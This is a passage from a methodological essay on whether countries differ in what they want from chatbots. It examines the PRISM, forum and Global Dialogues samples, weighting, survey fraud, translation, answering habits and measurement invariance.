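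According to the paper, the default answers leaned heavily toward self-expression. Someone who wanted that kind of answer could often get it by choosing the default, but the main analysis left those choices out. Americans and Indians may look alike in the remaining data partly because the analysis removed the choices on which they differed.

This effect could be large. If every default answer counted as self-expression and each country's other choices averaged out to "balanced", the American average on that dimension would be about 0.81 and the Indian average about 0.68. When the researchers plotted the scores with the default included, all five countries leaned toward self-expression, though each still had many people on the survival side. Scores on the other dimension remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

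Counting the default also has drawbacks. The default often gave people two self-expression answers to choose from, which would push the scores toward self-expression whatever people's values. Americans might also have chosen the default more often because it was clear or well written in English. The Indian rate of 35% is the closest to the 25% that random choice would produce, so some of the difference between countries could reflect how carefully people read the answers.

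Even so, differences between the five countries again accounted for only a small share of the variation in whether people picked the default (about 3%), although the United States and India were 26 points apart.

The choice of prompts also made national differences less likely to appear. The paper itself suggests that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and nonpolitical. Religious beliefs, for example, rarely affect what people want to know about the Normans. The researchers had given priority to the dimensions that most divided individuals in the exploratory study, and they left some prompts untranslated because those prompts did not suit other cultures. These decisions were sensible for a study of individual variety, but they favored finding differences within countries over differences between them.

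Someone who believes in cultural regions could therefore accept the result and still think that a Brazilian and an Italian who want similar help with a speech might disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. The survey is good evidence against using the cultural map to set defaults for ordinary tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about contested subjects.

### Gender, education and region in PRISM

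If people differ mainly within countries, the differences might follow familiar social groups. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined this with regressions on the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imagined AI model. Each regression estimated how much more or less likely a group was to make a particular request than a comparison group, with traits such as age, work, English proficiency and experience with language models held constant. These are the effects that their main text highlights for gender, education and cultural region, in percentage points:

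| Request | Men | People with a graduate or professional degree | Cultural regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | | +10.7 | Latin America, −13.3 |
| A helpful, friendly manner | −12.5 | −8.8 | |
| Politeness | −5.6 | −11.2 | |
| Careful, evidence-based judgment | | +11.9 | Germanic Europe, +21.4 |
| Openness to different perspectives | | +6.8 | Sub-Saharan Africa, −8.0 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | | | Nordic countries, +19.2; Central and Eastern Europe, +8.7 |
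| Creativity and curiosity | −4.1 | | |

Most of these effects are between 4 and 14 points, whichever trait is involved, but the two largest are regional. Region matters even more for human likeness. Among people who mentioned it, those from Germanic Europe were 63 points less likely to favor it than those from English-speaking countries, though this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 24 to 100 points. Men and women did not differ reliably on human likeness. On guardrails, by contrast, among people who mentioned them, men were 26 points less likely than others to favor them, and no region stood out reliably.

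A large effect in a region with few participants explains little of the total variation. The margin of error for Germanic Europe suggests that only about 50 participants came from there. If so, the region's 21-point effect would account for about 1% of the variation in who asked for careful judgment. The 12.5-point effect of gender would account for about 2% of the variation in who asked for a friendly manner, if half the participants were men. Knowing a person's region or gender would not help a company much in guessing what that person wants.

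The figures are also less certain than they look. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used an automated method to find which categories helped to predict each request, merged the others, and then ran the regressions on the same data, which makes the patterns seem more reliable than they are. Some numbers also differ slightly between the text and the appendix. For example, the effect for Germanic Europe is 21 points in the text and 24 in the appendix. People also wrote only what came to mind, so a man who did not ask for politeness might still object to a rude chatbot.

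The sample is especially weak for comparing regions. Its African participants all came from one country and its South American participants from two, so "Sub-Saharan Africa" in the table means English-speaking crowdworkers from a single country. The regressions also compare regions rather than countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not report how much of the variation all the traits together explain.

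Chang and colleagues report that in Meta and Stanford's forum, people who had used AI chatbots and people who had not generally held similar views. Non-users were more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive, but the gaps usually narrowed after deliberation.

These findings suggest that much of the disagreement within countries is among people in the same large social groups. Two women of the same age and education in the same city may want different things from a chatbot because one enjoys small talk and the other is in a hurry. A company that replaced country defaults with defaults for men and women would still overlook these differences. It could avoid this by letting people state their own preferences.

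### When a small share still matters

Treating countries differently can still be justified when the between-country share is small, if their majorities are on opposite sides. The forum's proposal to personalize chatbots with online activity had a between-country share of only 6.6%. Suppose a company had to turn this feature on or off by default, and that "on" suits people who favor the proposal and "off" suits everyone else. A single setting for all four countries would suit about 50% of people. Turning the feature on in Brazil and Spain and off in Germany and the United States would suit 62%.

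The proposal to draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made had a similar share, 5.4%, but a majority supported it in every country except Spain, where 47.9% did. A single rule would suit 58.6% of people, and separate rules for each country would raise that only to 59.7%. Companies setting defaults therefore need to know both the share and where majorities differ.

Small differences in averages can also become large differences at the extremes. Suppose people in two countries rate how offensive they find a joke, the ratings in each country form a bell curve of the same width, and the between-country share is 5%. A random person from the more easily offended country would be more offended than a random person from the other only 63% of the time. But if 2.3% of people in the less easily offended country would stop using a chatbot over the joke, about 6% would in the more easily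 offended one. A company worried about serious offense would therefore face a problem more than twice as large there.

Averaging over many topics can hide the few where countries disagree. If the between-country share were 1% for 95 kinds of request and 30% for another five, the average would be about 2.5%, and a company that saw only the average would probably treat everyone alike. The low shares calculated here come mostly from proposals about privacy, predictability and companionship and from everyday prompts, so they don't rule out much larger shares on religion, gender roles or criticism of a government.

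## The case that sampling produces the differences

Every gap between countries described so far was measured between the people who took part. If a panel in São Paulo attracts mostly young professionals and one in Leipzig attracts mostly retirees, Brazil and Germany will look different even if Brazilians and Germans of the same age and background agree. Sampling can also make countries look alike if researchers reach the same kind of educated internet user everywhere.

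### Who took part in the 2023 forum

For Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues give the number of people left after each stage of recruitment:

| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed by YouGov | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
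| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |

A third of the people interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited did. At those rates, only about 13% of the people interviewed would have taken part even if YouGov had invited everyone who was interested. Selection also differed by country. Brazilians were the most likely to express interest (38%, compared with 30% of Germans) but the least likely to take part once invited (32%, compared with 40% or more elsewhere).

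YouGov corrected the samples with a method called raking, which changes how much each person's answers count until the sample matches the population by age and gender. It then does the same for education. This disturbs the first match, so the method repeats both steps until the sample matches the population on all three.

Suppose people over 54 are 20% of a sample of 400 but 40% of the population. Weighting would count each of them as two people and everyone else as 0.75. If 60% of the older people and 80% of the younger ones support a proposal, weighting lowers the result from 76% to 72%, which is correct for that population. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, since the 400 people provide as much information as a random sample of 320.

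Giving older participants more weight works only if they resemble the older people who did not take part. If only the 70-year-olds most interested in chatbots will spend a weekend discussing them, counting each participant twice doubles their influence without making them more typical. Weighting also can't represent a group if nobody from it took part.

Comparing the participants with the control group before deliberation partly checks whether those who turned up differed from other interested people. With 36 proposals, chance alone should produce about two statistically significant differences per country. Chang and colleagues found three in Brazil, two in Spain, one in the United States and 13 in Germany.

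They describe the German differences as small, since the largest was 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the differences form a pattern, so the German results partly reflect who came. Compared with the control group, the Germans who came were warier of chatbot romance, undisclosed AI and the use of their online activity, and keener on scientific and globally recognized sources.

### Sampling bias and the age of a country

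In the forum, 52% of the Germans but only 19% of the Brazilians were over 54. This is sampling bias only to the extent that the samples differ from the two populations. Germany's population is older than Brazil's, and if a survey matches each country's age mix, its national results correctly reflect what each public wants. But those results don't show whether Germans and Brazilians of the same age disagree.

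Age standardization answers that second question. An analyst finds the level of support within each age group in each country, then calculates what overall support would be if both countries had the same age mix. In these invented cases, the common mix has 35% of people over 54:

| Support by age | Brazil, actual ages | Germany, actual ages | Brazil, common ages | Germany, common ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
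| Both countries: 80% of younger people, 60% of older people | 76% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Brazil: 85% and 65%; Germany: 75% and 55% | 81% | 65% | 78% | 68% |

In the first case, age produces the whole gap. In the second, people of the same age differ by 10 points, and age adds almost 7 more.

Age alone cannot explain the forum's largest gap, the 33 points between Brazil and Germany on using online activity to personalize answers. These age mixes could produce it only if every participant under 55 favored the proposal and every older one opposed it.

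Age could explain more of the smaller gaps. Before deliberation, Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more favorable than older Americans to using chatbots for romance, for any legal purpose or for help with human relationships. Among the participants, 62% of Germans and about 31% of Brazilians were 45 or older. If age mattered as much in those two countries, it would account for 6 to 12 points of the 15-point gap between them on legal uses. It probably accounts for less, because Chang and colleagues found that age groups in Brazil and Germany generally agreed.

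Standardizing the real results would require reliable figures for each age group, but some groups are tiny. Only 28 German participants were under 25. An analyst also could not assume that support falls steadily with age, because in Spain the youngest and oldest participants largely agreed in rejecting offensive chatbots, while those in between were more tolerant.

### Samples too small to compare

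The eighth round of the Global Dialogues had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. That is an average of 16 per country. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share in favor and n is the number of people. If support is 50%, these are the margins, in percentage points either way:

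| Participants per country | One country | Difference between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (Global Dialogue 8, average) | 24 | 34 |
| 400 (2023 forum, approximately) | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 (Gallup, minimum) | 3 | 4 |
| 3,000 (YouGov survey of choices among chatbot answers) | 2 | 3 |

If support were exactly 50% in all 64 countries, samples of 16 people would still typically produce a ranking that runs from about 20% to about 80%. The Collective Intelligence Project says its survey is not a nationally representative poll and did not aim for precision at the country level. It reports that 75% of participants in Indonesia but only 10% of Buddhists agreed that guaranteed income would breed laziness. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the project chose it as an example of sharp disagreement, and small groups are the most likely to produce extreme figures.

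Even regional figures may rest on one or two countries. Prolific, which recruits the participants, says it allots places by each region's share of the world's population. In regions where people are hard to reach, it accepts them from any country on a first-come, first-served basis.

The formula assumes random samples, so the true uncertainty is usually greater. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) calculates the effective sample size of seven rounds of the Global Dialogues after weighting them to match the world by country, gender and age. An average round has about 1,075 participants but is only as precise as a random sample of 189, which raises the margin of error for a worldwide figure from 3 points to 7. Weighting alone would reduce the effective sample size to about 350. It falls further because the calculation could match only about half of the participants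 to groups in the population data. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduces it to 96, because so few participants live in rural areas.

Gallup's samples are also somewhat less precise than their size suggests. Cave reports margins of error of 2.2 to 4.9 points for its 37 countries. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country, but a simple random sample of 400 would have a margin of 4.9 points.

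Some of the forum's results also come from very small groups. Chang and colleagues report that Spanish participants with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less favorable to predictable answers than other Spanish participants were. According to one of their tables, that group made up 0.98% of the Spanish participants, or about four people.

### Who is missing

Large surveys can leave out large parts of a population. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and South Africa, but recruited all of them from the online panels of the firm Dynata. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google, also online. The studies that ask most directly about behavior norms miss different people:

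| Source | Who could take part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | English-speaking crowdworkers | People without English, and nearly all of Africa and South America |
| Anthropic's interviews | Claude users | People who use another chatbot or none |
| Global Dialogues | People registered with Prolific | People offline and most rural people; 67% of round 8 was under 35 |
| 2023 forum | YouGov panel members free for a weekend | People offline and people uninterested in the event |

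Many of the people missing from the samples have little or no experience of AI. In the median country of the 37 Gallup surveyed, 57% of respondents had never tried it. In the eighth Global Dialogue, by contrast, 98% said they encountered AI systems at least weekly. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026) reports 74% AI adoption across 44 countries. These surveys cover different countries and may define AI use differently, so sampling may not explain the whole contrast.

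Leaving out non-users could change the results considerably. Among the forum's Americans, people who had used chatbots were 20 to 30 points more favorable than others to using them in any way, including for romance. If the same gap existed in a country where 57% of people had never tried AI, a survey of users alone would overstate support by 11 to 17 points. But in the other three countries, users and non-users mostly agreed. Non-users also aren't always the most negative. Gallup found that 74% of Americans who had never used AI were worried about it, compared with 80% of those who used it less than daily and 68% of daily users.

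Quotas do not solve this problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* set quotas for education, so its Indian sample should include people with little schooling. But those people joined an online panel, and they may resemble Dynata's panelists in Britain more than their neighbors do. *Towards the study of world misinformation* warns that platforms such as Prolific have concentrated research on people who are typically young and educated. Online surveys may therefore understate national differences as well as exaggerate them.

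Telephone and in-person interviews reach some of the people these panels miss. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* describes a 2025 survey of national samples that used both, along with online interviews. Most people selected at random still do not take part. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its randomly recruited American panel, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. A low rate does not prove that the results are wrong, and Hadfield and Konya cite research that found little relationship between response rates and bias. Random selection does keep out people who would enroll themselves to earn money, some of whom do not answer honestly.

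### False answers in online panels

The clearest recent example is a report commissioned by the Bible Society, which claimed that the share of people in England and Wales who go to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. It used online surveys by YouGov, the firm that recruited participants for both the 2023 forum and the 15,000-person survey of choices among chatbot answers. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) pointed out that a survey of randomly selected people in Britain showed the share of churchgoing Christians falling from 12% to 9% over the same years.

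YouGov then re-examined its 2024 data with new tools and found fraudulent respondents, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. These respondents were concentrated in demographic groups that the survey had emphasized. The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026, and YouGov apologized and took full responsibility, according to Lamb's CNN article *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits*.

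This does not show that YouGov's samples on AI contained fraud. The forum's participants were harder to fake than most respondents because they had to spend a weekend in moderated video discussions. People in the forum's control group and the larger survey did not have to do this, so those samples lacked that protection.

False answers could create differences between countries if their samples differ in age. In one Pew study, 12% of young people in online opt-in samples claimed to be licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Young opt-in respondents were also much more likely to answer "yes" whatever the truth. In the forum, 47% of Brazilians and 20% of Germans were under 35. If 12% of participants under 35 and 1% of the rest agreed with everything, a proposal with real support of 50% in both countries would get 53% in Brazil and 52% in Germany. False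 answers would distort rare opinions far more, and a proposal with real support of 2% would get 8% in Brazil and 5% in Germany.

Language models may make the problem worse. Pew reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood showed how easily people can program them to complete opt-in surveys under several invented identities and evade the survey firms' checks. But if the same few models answered surveys about chatbots on behalf of people in Brazil and Germany, the two publics would probably look more alike than they are.

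### Which differences survive

The forum's control group makes it possible to check the gaps between Brazil and Germany, the pair of countries that differed most in age. These are the differences in average ratings before deliberation, on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Gap among participants | Gap in the control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Use online activity to personalize (permission not mentioned) | 2.97 | 2.11 |
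| Draw perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | 2.56 | 1.73 |
| Use online activity to personalize, with the user's permission | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| Let an entertaining character respond in ways, or on topics, that some find offensive | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Let users interact in any legal way they like, informed or not | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 0.86 | 0.09 |

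Brazilians gave the higher rating each time. The last gap almost disappears in the control groups, so the apparent disagreement about romance probably came from which Germans took part. The first two gaps shrink by about 30% but remain large.

The gap on online activity would probably remain if uninterested people were included. Before deliberation, 69.6% of Brazilian participants and 32.6% of German participants supported the proposal. If they were typical of interested people in their countries, and uninterested people in both countries were evenly split, overall support would be about 58% in Brazil and 45% in Germany. With uninterested Brazilians still evenly split, about 68% of uninterested Germans would have to be in favor to close the gap, which would reverse the pattern among interested people. This calculation leaves out people who never joined a YouGov panel.

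The finding that telling users what a chatbot does matters to people is also fairly secure, because it compares two answers from the same person. Someone unusually fond of AI may rate both versions of a proposal highly, but subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the effect of that enthusiasm. In the control groups, ratings for using past conversations were 1.8 to 2.4 points higher in every country when the user was informed.

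Many of the smaller differences between countries could be sampling error. A gap of less than about 7 points between two of the forum's countries could easily be chance, and country rankings from a single Global Dialogue would be almost meaningless. The gap Gallup found between China and the United States on whether AI will improve daily life is far too large to be sampling error, although fear of answering truthfully could affect it.

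PRISM's regional differences are harder to judge. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adjusted them for traits such as age and education, but PRISM missed Germans who would not write to a chatbot in English, and no adjustment can show what they would have asked for.

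## The case that translation and answering styles produce the differences

Asking questions in German lets researchers include Germans who don't write in English, but the Germans and Americans then answer slightly different questions. They may also have different habits of answering. Either difference could produce a gap between the two countries' answers even if their people want the same thing from a chatbot, and a better sample would not remove it.

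### How a question changes in translation

Some words have no exact equivalent in another language. English distinguishes safety from security, while German uses "Sicherheit" for both. Germans who say "Sicherheit" matters in a chatbot may be thinking of hackers, while Americans who say "safety" matters may be thinking of dangerous advice. In their survey of Germany and the United States, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch avoided much of this problem by spelling out the goal as measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content.

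Translating a chatbot's answers is harder still, because languages differ in how they address people. English has one word for "you", but a translator has to choose between the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous" in French, and make similar choices in Italian and Hindi. The survey of 15,000 people in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used answers translated into these three languages and Portuguese. A French participant who passed over an answer may have disliked its values or just its tone.

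People can also understand an accurate translation in different ways. The World Values Survey asked people in 60 countries how essential it is to democracy that people obey their rulers. Some researchers treat agreement as an authoritarian misunderstanding of democracy. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* points out that no democracy could survive if its citizens refused to obey the government's decrees. Someone who agrees may just believe in following the law.

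Survey teams often begin with parallel translation, in which two translators work independently from the same original. A reviewer who knows the subject then goes through both versions with them, and disagreements may show that the original was ambiguous. The team settles on one version and pretests it in each country, for example with cognitive interviews like Gallup's. An older check is to translate the result back into the original language, but this can miss errors. "Sicherheit" may come back as "safety" even if German readers understand it differently.

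The clearest way to measure the effect of language is to recruit bilingual people and randomly assign each to take a survey in one of their languages. The two groups should then have the same views on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the language. The survey of 15,000 people can't be used for this test because its Indian participants chose between Hindi and English themselves. Those who chose English may have had more schooling or lived in larger cities.

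Suppose 60% of the English readers and 50% of the Hindi readers had preferred a secular answer. If researchers then randomly assigned bilingual Indians to read in English or Hindi, and 56% and 53% preferred the secular answer, language would account for about 3 of the 10 points among bilinguals. The rest would probably reflect who chose which language. This experiment could not separate a faulty translation from an effect of the language itself, which might, for example, bring family to mind in Hindi and work in English.

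Language can also change the answers people choose from. In the same study, the 21 AI models' answers to English prompts almost exclusively reflected secular-rational and self-expression values, but some models shifted toward traditional and survival values when prompted in Hindi. If people rated live conversations in their own languages, Hindi and English speakers would be judging different replies, so their ratings could differ even if their preferences did not. The survey avoided this problem by translating one set of answers for everyone.

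### What accessibility meant in Nigeria, Germany and Japan

Different meanings can hide disagreement as well as create it. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops held in July and August 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Germany and 23 in Japan. In small groups, participants imagined a desirable future with generative AI in education, public services or the arts, then planned how to reach it. Local partners and four outside reviewers commented on the materials, which the team translated and pretested. A trained facilitator at each table explained every step.

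All 14 groups wanted AI to make something accessible to all of society. In education, the Nigerian groups wanted better results from the existing school system, while the Japanese and German groups wanted personalized teaching.

Eleven groups also said AI itself had to be accessible. Nigerian participants wanted affordable tools, better internet connections and teachers who understand AI. Japanese participants talked more about digital skills, because they worried that people without them would be left behind. Hohendanner and colleagues say the German groups shared this focus on skills, but the paper's table of requirements shows that German groups also asked for hardware and affordable prices.

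If a survey had asked these participants whether AI in education should be accessible, nearly all of them would probably have said yes. But the survey would not show who wanted a chatbot that runs on a cheap phone with a slow connection and who wanted one that tailors each lesson to the student. PRISM's participants likewise used "truthfulness" to ask for several different things.

The agreement on accessibility may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the results. Teams in each country coded their own groups' notes, then met online and merged their categories into a common set, which makes shared themes easier to find, though they kept categories that appeared in only one country. The participants were also fairly well-educated volunteers who chose their own topics. All five Nigerian groups chose education, compared with three in Japan and two in Germany, so the contrast between countries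 on education comes from only ten groups.

### People who agree more readily

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way, such as agreeing or choosing the most extreme options, regardless of the question's content. Suppose half the people in each of two countries want chatbots to joke with users. Everyone in country A answers sincerely, but in country B, one in five of those who disagree with a statement say they agree, to be polite or to finish sooner.

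| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Want chatbots to joke | 50% | 50% |
| Agree that "a chatbot should joke with users" | 50% | 60% |
| Agree that "a chatbot should avoid joking with users" | 50% | 60% |

Researchers would conclude that people in B like jokes more if they used only the first statement, and the opposite if they used only the second.

Some people habitually choose the ends of a scale. Suppose countries A and B are each split evenly between supporters and opponents. If supporters in A choose 4 out of 5 and opponents choose 2, while those in B choose 5 and 1, both countries average 3, but half of the people in B "strongly agree" and nobody in A does.

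A habit of agreeing cannot explain the largest gap in Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum, the 33 points between Brazil and Germany on using online activity to personalize answers. If Brazilians had the same views as Germans, about 48% of the Brazilians who did not approve would have had to say that they did. The same habit would have raised Brazilian support for humanlike chatbots that don't reveal they are AI from the German level of 14.8% to about 56%, but the actual figure was 23.6%.

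A weaker readiness to agree could still have affected the results. Brazilian support was higher than German support on 21 of the 28 proposals in the tables above, and it averaged 5 points higher across all 28. If that readiness explained the whole 5 points, the real gap on online activity would be about 28 points instead of 33, and the 3-point Brazilian lead on using past conversations with the user's knowledge would become a 2-point German lead.

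### Four ways to correct for answering habits

Centering subtracts each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. Someone who rates three goals 9, 8 and 7 and someone who rates them 6, 5 and 4 both end up with 1, 0 and −1. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, Americans gave higher ratings than Germans on all four criteria for an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Centering the published averages changes the comparison considerably:

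| Criterion | American lead, original | American lead, centered |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Efforts to find and reduce bias | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 0.12 | −0.42 |

Relative to their other ratings, Germans put more weight on safety than Americans did. This comparison, which centers each rating on the average of all four, is better if Americans just tend to give high numbers. But the preprint suggests that Americans may care more about all four criteria because more of them use AI, and centering would then remove a real difference. With only four criteria, centering also makes each result depend on the others. If Americans had rated accuracy one point higher, each of their other centered ratings would have fallen by a quarter of a point.

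Balanced wording pairs each statement with its opposite. In the example about jokes, 60% of people in country B agree with the first statement and 40% reject the second, which averages to the correct 50%. The average is less accurate when opinion is lopsided. If 80% of people in B wanted jokes, 84% would agree with the first statement and 64% would reject the second, and the average, 74%, would be too low. Opposites are also hard to write, because someone who wants jokes in casual conversation but not about an illness could sincerely agree with both statements.

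A forced choice makes people pick one of two options, so there is no statement to agree with. In their study of Chinese and American participants, Ge and colleagues found the largest cultural differences on nine such choices. Participants' ratings also don't fit a simple habit of agreeing, since Chinese participants gave higher ratings than European Americans for connection with AI but lower ones for control over it. The main drawback of a forced choice, as with the Moral Machine, is that it doesn't show how strongly people feel, or whether they would prefer both options or neither.

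Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imagined cases that everyone rates on the same scale as their own preference. A survey might describe three chatbots. One refuses only requests for help with weapons, another also refuses to discuss poisonous household products, and a third refuses anything about chemicals. Participants rate how strict each chatbot is from 1 to 10, then say how strict they would like a chatbot to be:

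| | Weapons only | Also household poisons | All chemicals | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in Lagos | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Participant in Osaka | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Both participants in this invented example say 6, but the one in Lagos wants a chatbot stricter than the second description, and the one in Osaka wants a more lenient one. The method works only if people in both places imagine the same chatbots when they read the descriptions, and if each person rates the descriptions and their own preference by the same standard. It also makes the survey longer, and the descriptions need translating too.

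### When answers can be compared

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question or scale relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. Researchers usually express that relationship with an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. Suppose the attitude is how much warmth people want from a chatbot, from 0 to 10, and they rate from 0 to 10 whether it should ask about their day. Without error, these would be the answers in three invented countries:

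| Country | Intercept | Loading | Answer if attitude is 2 | Answer if attitude is 5 | Answer if attitude is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

People in B answer 2 points higher than people in A with the same attitude, perhaps because B's translation says "may ask" instead of "should ask". In C, asking about someone's day might be a formality that has less to do with warmth.

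If the attitude is 8 among young people and 5 among older people in all three countries, the age gap in their answers will be 2.4 points in A and B but only 1.2 in C. Researchers therefore need equal loadings to compare how strongly an attitude is related to factors such as age or religion. To compare country averages, they need equal intercepts as well. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* calls these two conditions metric and scalar invariance. A weaker condition, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions belong together in every country.

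Researchers can't observe the attitude directly, so they estimate it from several questions meant to measure it. The test checks whether those questions behave consistently across countries. But if people in one country add a point to every answer, and all the questions have equal loadings, the test will miss the habit and the extra point will look like a stronger attitude. Reversed statements help expose this habit.

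A comparison can fail the strictest test and still be useful. The same paper examined how nearly 90,000 people in 60 countries rated three features that people may consider essential to democracy: free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. The intercepts failed the standard tests and clearly deviated in 37% to 55% of countries, depending on the question. But a more tolerant method, called alignment, recovered country averages almost perfectly in simulations. Simple averages of the three ratings gave broadly similar results, although some countries changed rank significantly.

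### The dispute over the World Values Survey scales

Political scientists disagree about whether the scales behind the cultural map meet these conditions. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested them with data from 1981 to 2014. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) reports that they concluded the scales were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western ones. Sokolov notes that their test of a newer, related index covered only four of ten cultural zones, and that three of those four included only one country each. Rudnev (2016) writes in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he tried a similar analysis of self-expression values, but the answers differed so much between countries that his statistical models produced no solution.

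Sokolov's own test covered all ten zones and examined the newer index, Welzel's emancipative values, which combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, gender equality, people's say in decisions, and the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. In every zone, at least one question was weakly, negatively or not at all related to the others. Only the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality were comparable across all the countries, and only under a less strict version of the test. Questions about abortion and homosexuality also help define the two dimensions of the cultural map, so the map's differences on those subjects have better support than its other differences.

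Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that critics were applying the wrong standard. They argued that their scales describe the values prevalent in a society, and that individuals' answers to the different questions need not correlate. Similarly, a cost-of-living index can combine rent and food even if people with high rents do not spend more on food. They added that individual errors cancel out in national averages, and that a scale should be judged by its links to other things, such as democracy.

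Averaging many people's answers reduces the effect of mistakes that individuals make at random, but not the effect of a misleading translation, which affects everyone who reads it. Sokolov also found that measurement error could explain part of the strong relationship between national averages.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021) that scales with fixed ends can fail the test even when everyone understands the questions in the same way. For example, if 50% of people in one country say yes to each of two questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. If 95% of people in another country say yes to one and 70% to the other, the correlation cannot exceed 0.35. A researcher might mistake this lower correlation for a sign that people in the two countries understand the questions differently.

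Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statistical methods designed for answers in ordered categories can deal with this problem. They also said that Welzel and his coauthors had not adequately justified treating values like a cost-of-living index. Their most serious objection was that using a scale's correlations with other variables to show that its scores are comparable already assumes that they are. If translations in democratic countries happened to raise scores for self-expression, the scale would correlate with democracy partly because of that error.

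Welzel's side responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and an example, arguing that failed tests are a product of the arithmetic. The proof may well be correct, but it shows only that a failed test can have a harmless cause, not that the cause was harmless in a particular case. Sokolov's results also count against arithmetic as the whole explanation, since questions about divorce, abortion and homosexuality did well even though acceptance of them varies enormously around the world.

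Welzel and Inglehart defend the map's scales as descriptions of societies. In research on chatbots, however, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used the map's two dimensions to score individual participants, a use that Welzel and Inglehart's defense does not cover.

### Comparisons of chatbot norms without a test

Most findings on what people want from chatbots come from single questions, each about one proposal. An invariance test needs several questions about the same attitude, so researchers can't run one on the forum's results for a single proposal. They could test a scale that combines several answers, such as Ge and colleagues' nine choices. When a study reports no test, its country averages may still be right, but small gaps between them aren't reliable evidence that people want different things.

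Comparisons within a country are safer because everyone there reads the same translation. A habit of agreeing would have raised support for both versions of the forum's proposal on past conversations, so it cannot explain why people preferred the version in which the user knows. It is fairly safe to say that this preference appears in all four countries, but its exact size in each is less certain.

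Translation might explain the forum's large gap between Brazil and Germany on online activity, but a habit of agreeing cannot. If the Portuguese phrase for "online activity" suggested visits to a few websites and the German one suggested everything a person does online, Germans would have good reason to be warier. The gap was 25 points in the version that required permission, but this is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion if both versions used the same phrase. Asking participants in each country what they thought the phrase covered would help settle the question.

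In Davani and colleagues' study of offensive language, everyone read the comments in English, so translation of the comments didn't cause the differences between regions. Adding a definition of extremely offensive language shrank those differences, so some of them probably came from how people interpreted the scale.

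## How chatbots should treat religion and religious authority

People in two countries can understand "faith" differently, since they can do so even with a term like "online activity." The cultural map predicts that Jordanians and Americans care more than Swedes and Russians about whether a chatbot respects doctrine.

Requests that involve religion can call for quite different behavior:

- Describing a doctrine, such as what Catholics believe about communion.
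- Giving guidance or a ruling, such as whether a Muslim on antibiotics must fast.
- Criticizing or joking about a faith, as in a comedy sketch about a vain bishop.
- Assuming the user's own faith, as when a widow writes that she can't sleep and the chatbot suggests prayer.

A devout Muslim and an atheist could agree that a chatbot should describe Islam correctly but disagree about everything else on this list. Most of the direct evidence comes from American surveys, so it shows more about how Americans differ from one another than about how they differ from Indonesians or Nigerians.

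### Describing a doctrine

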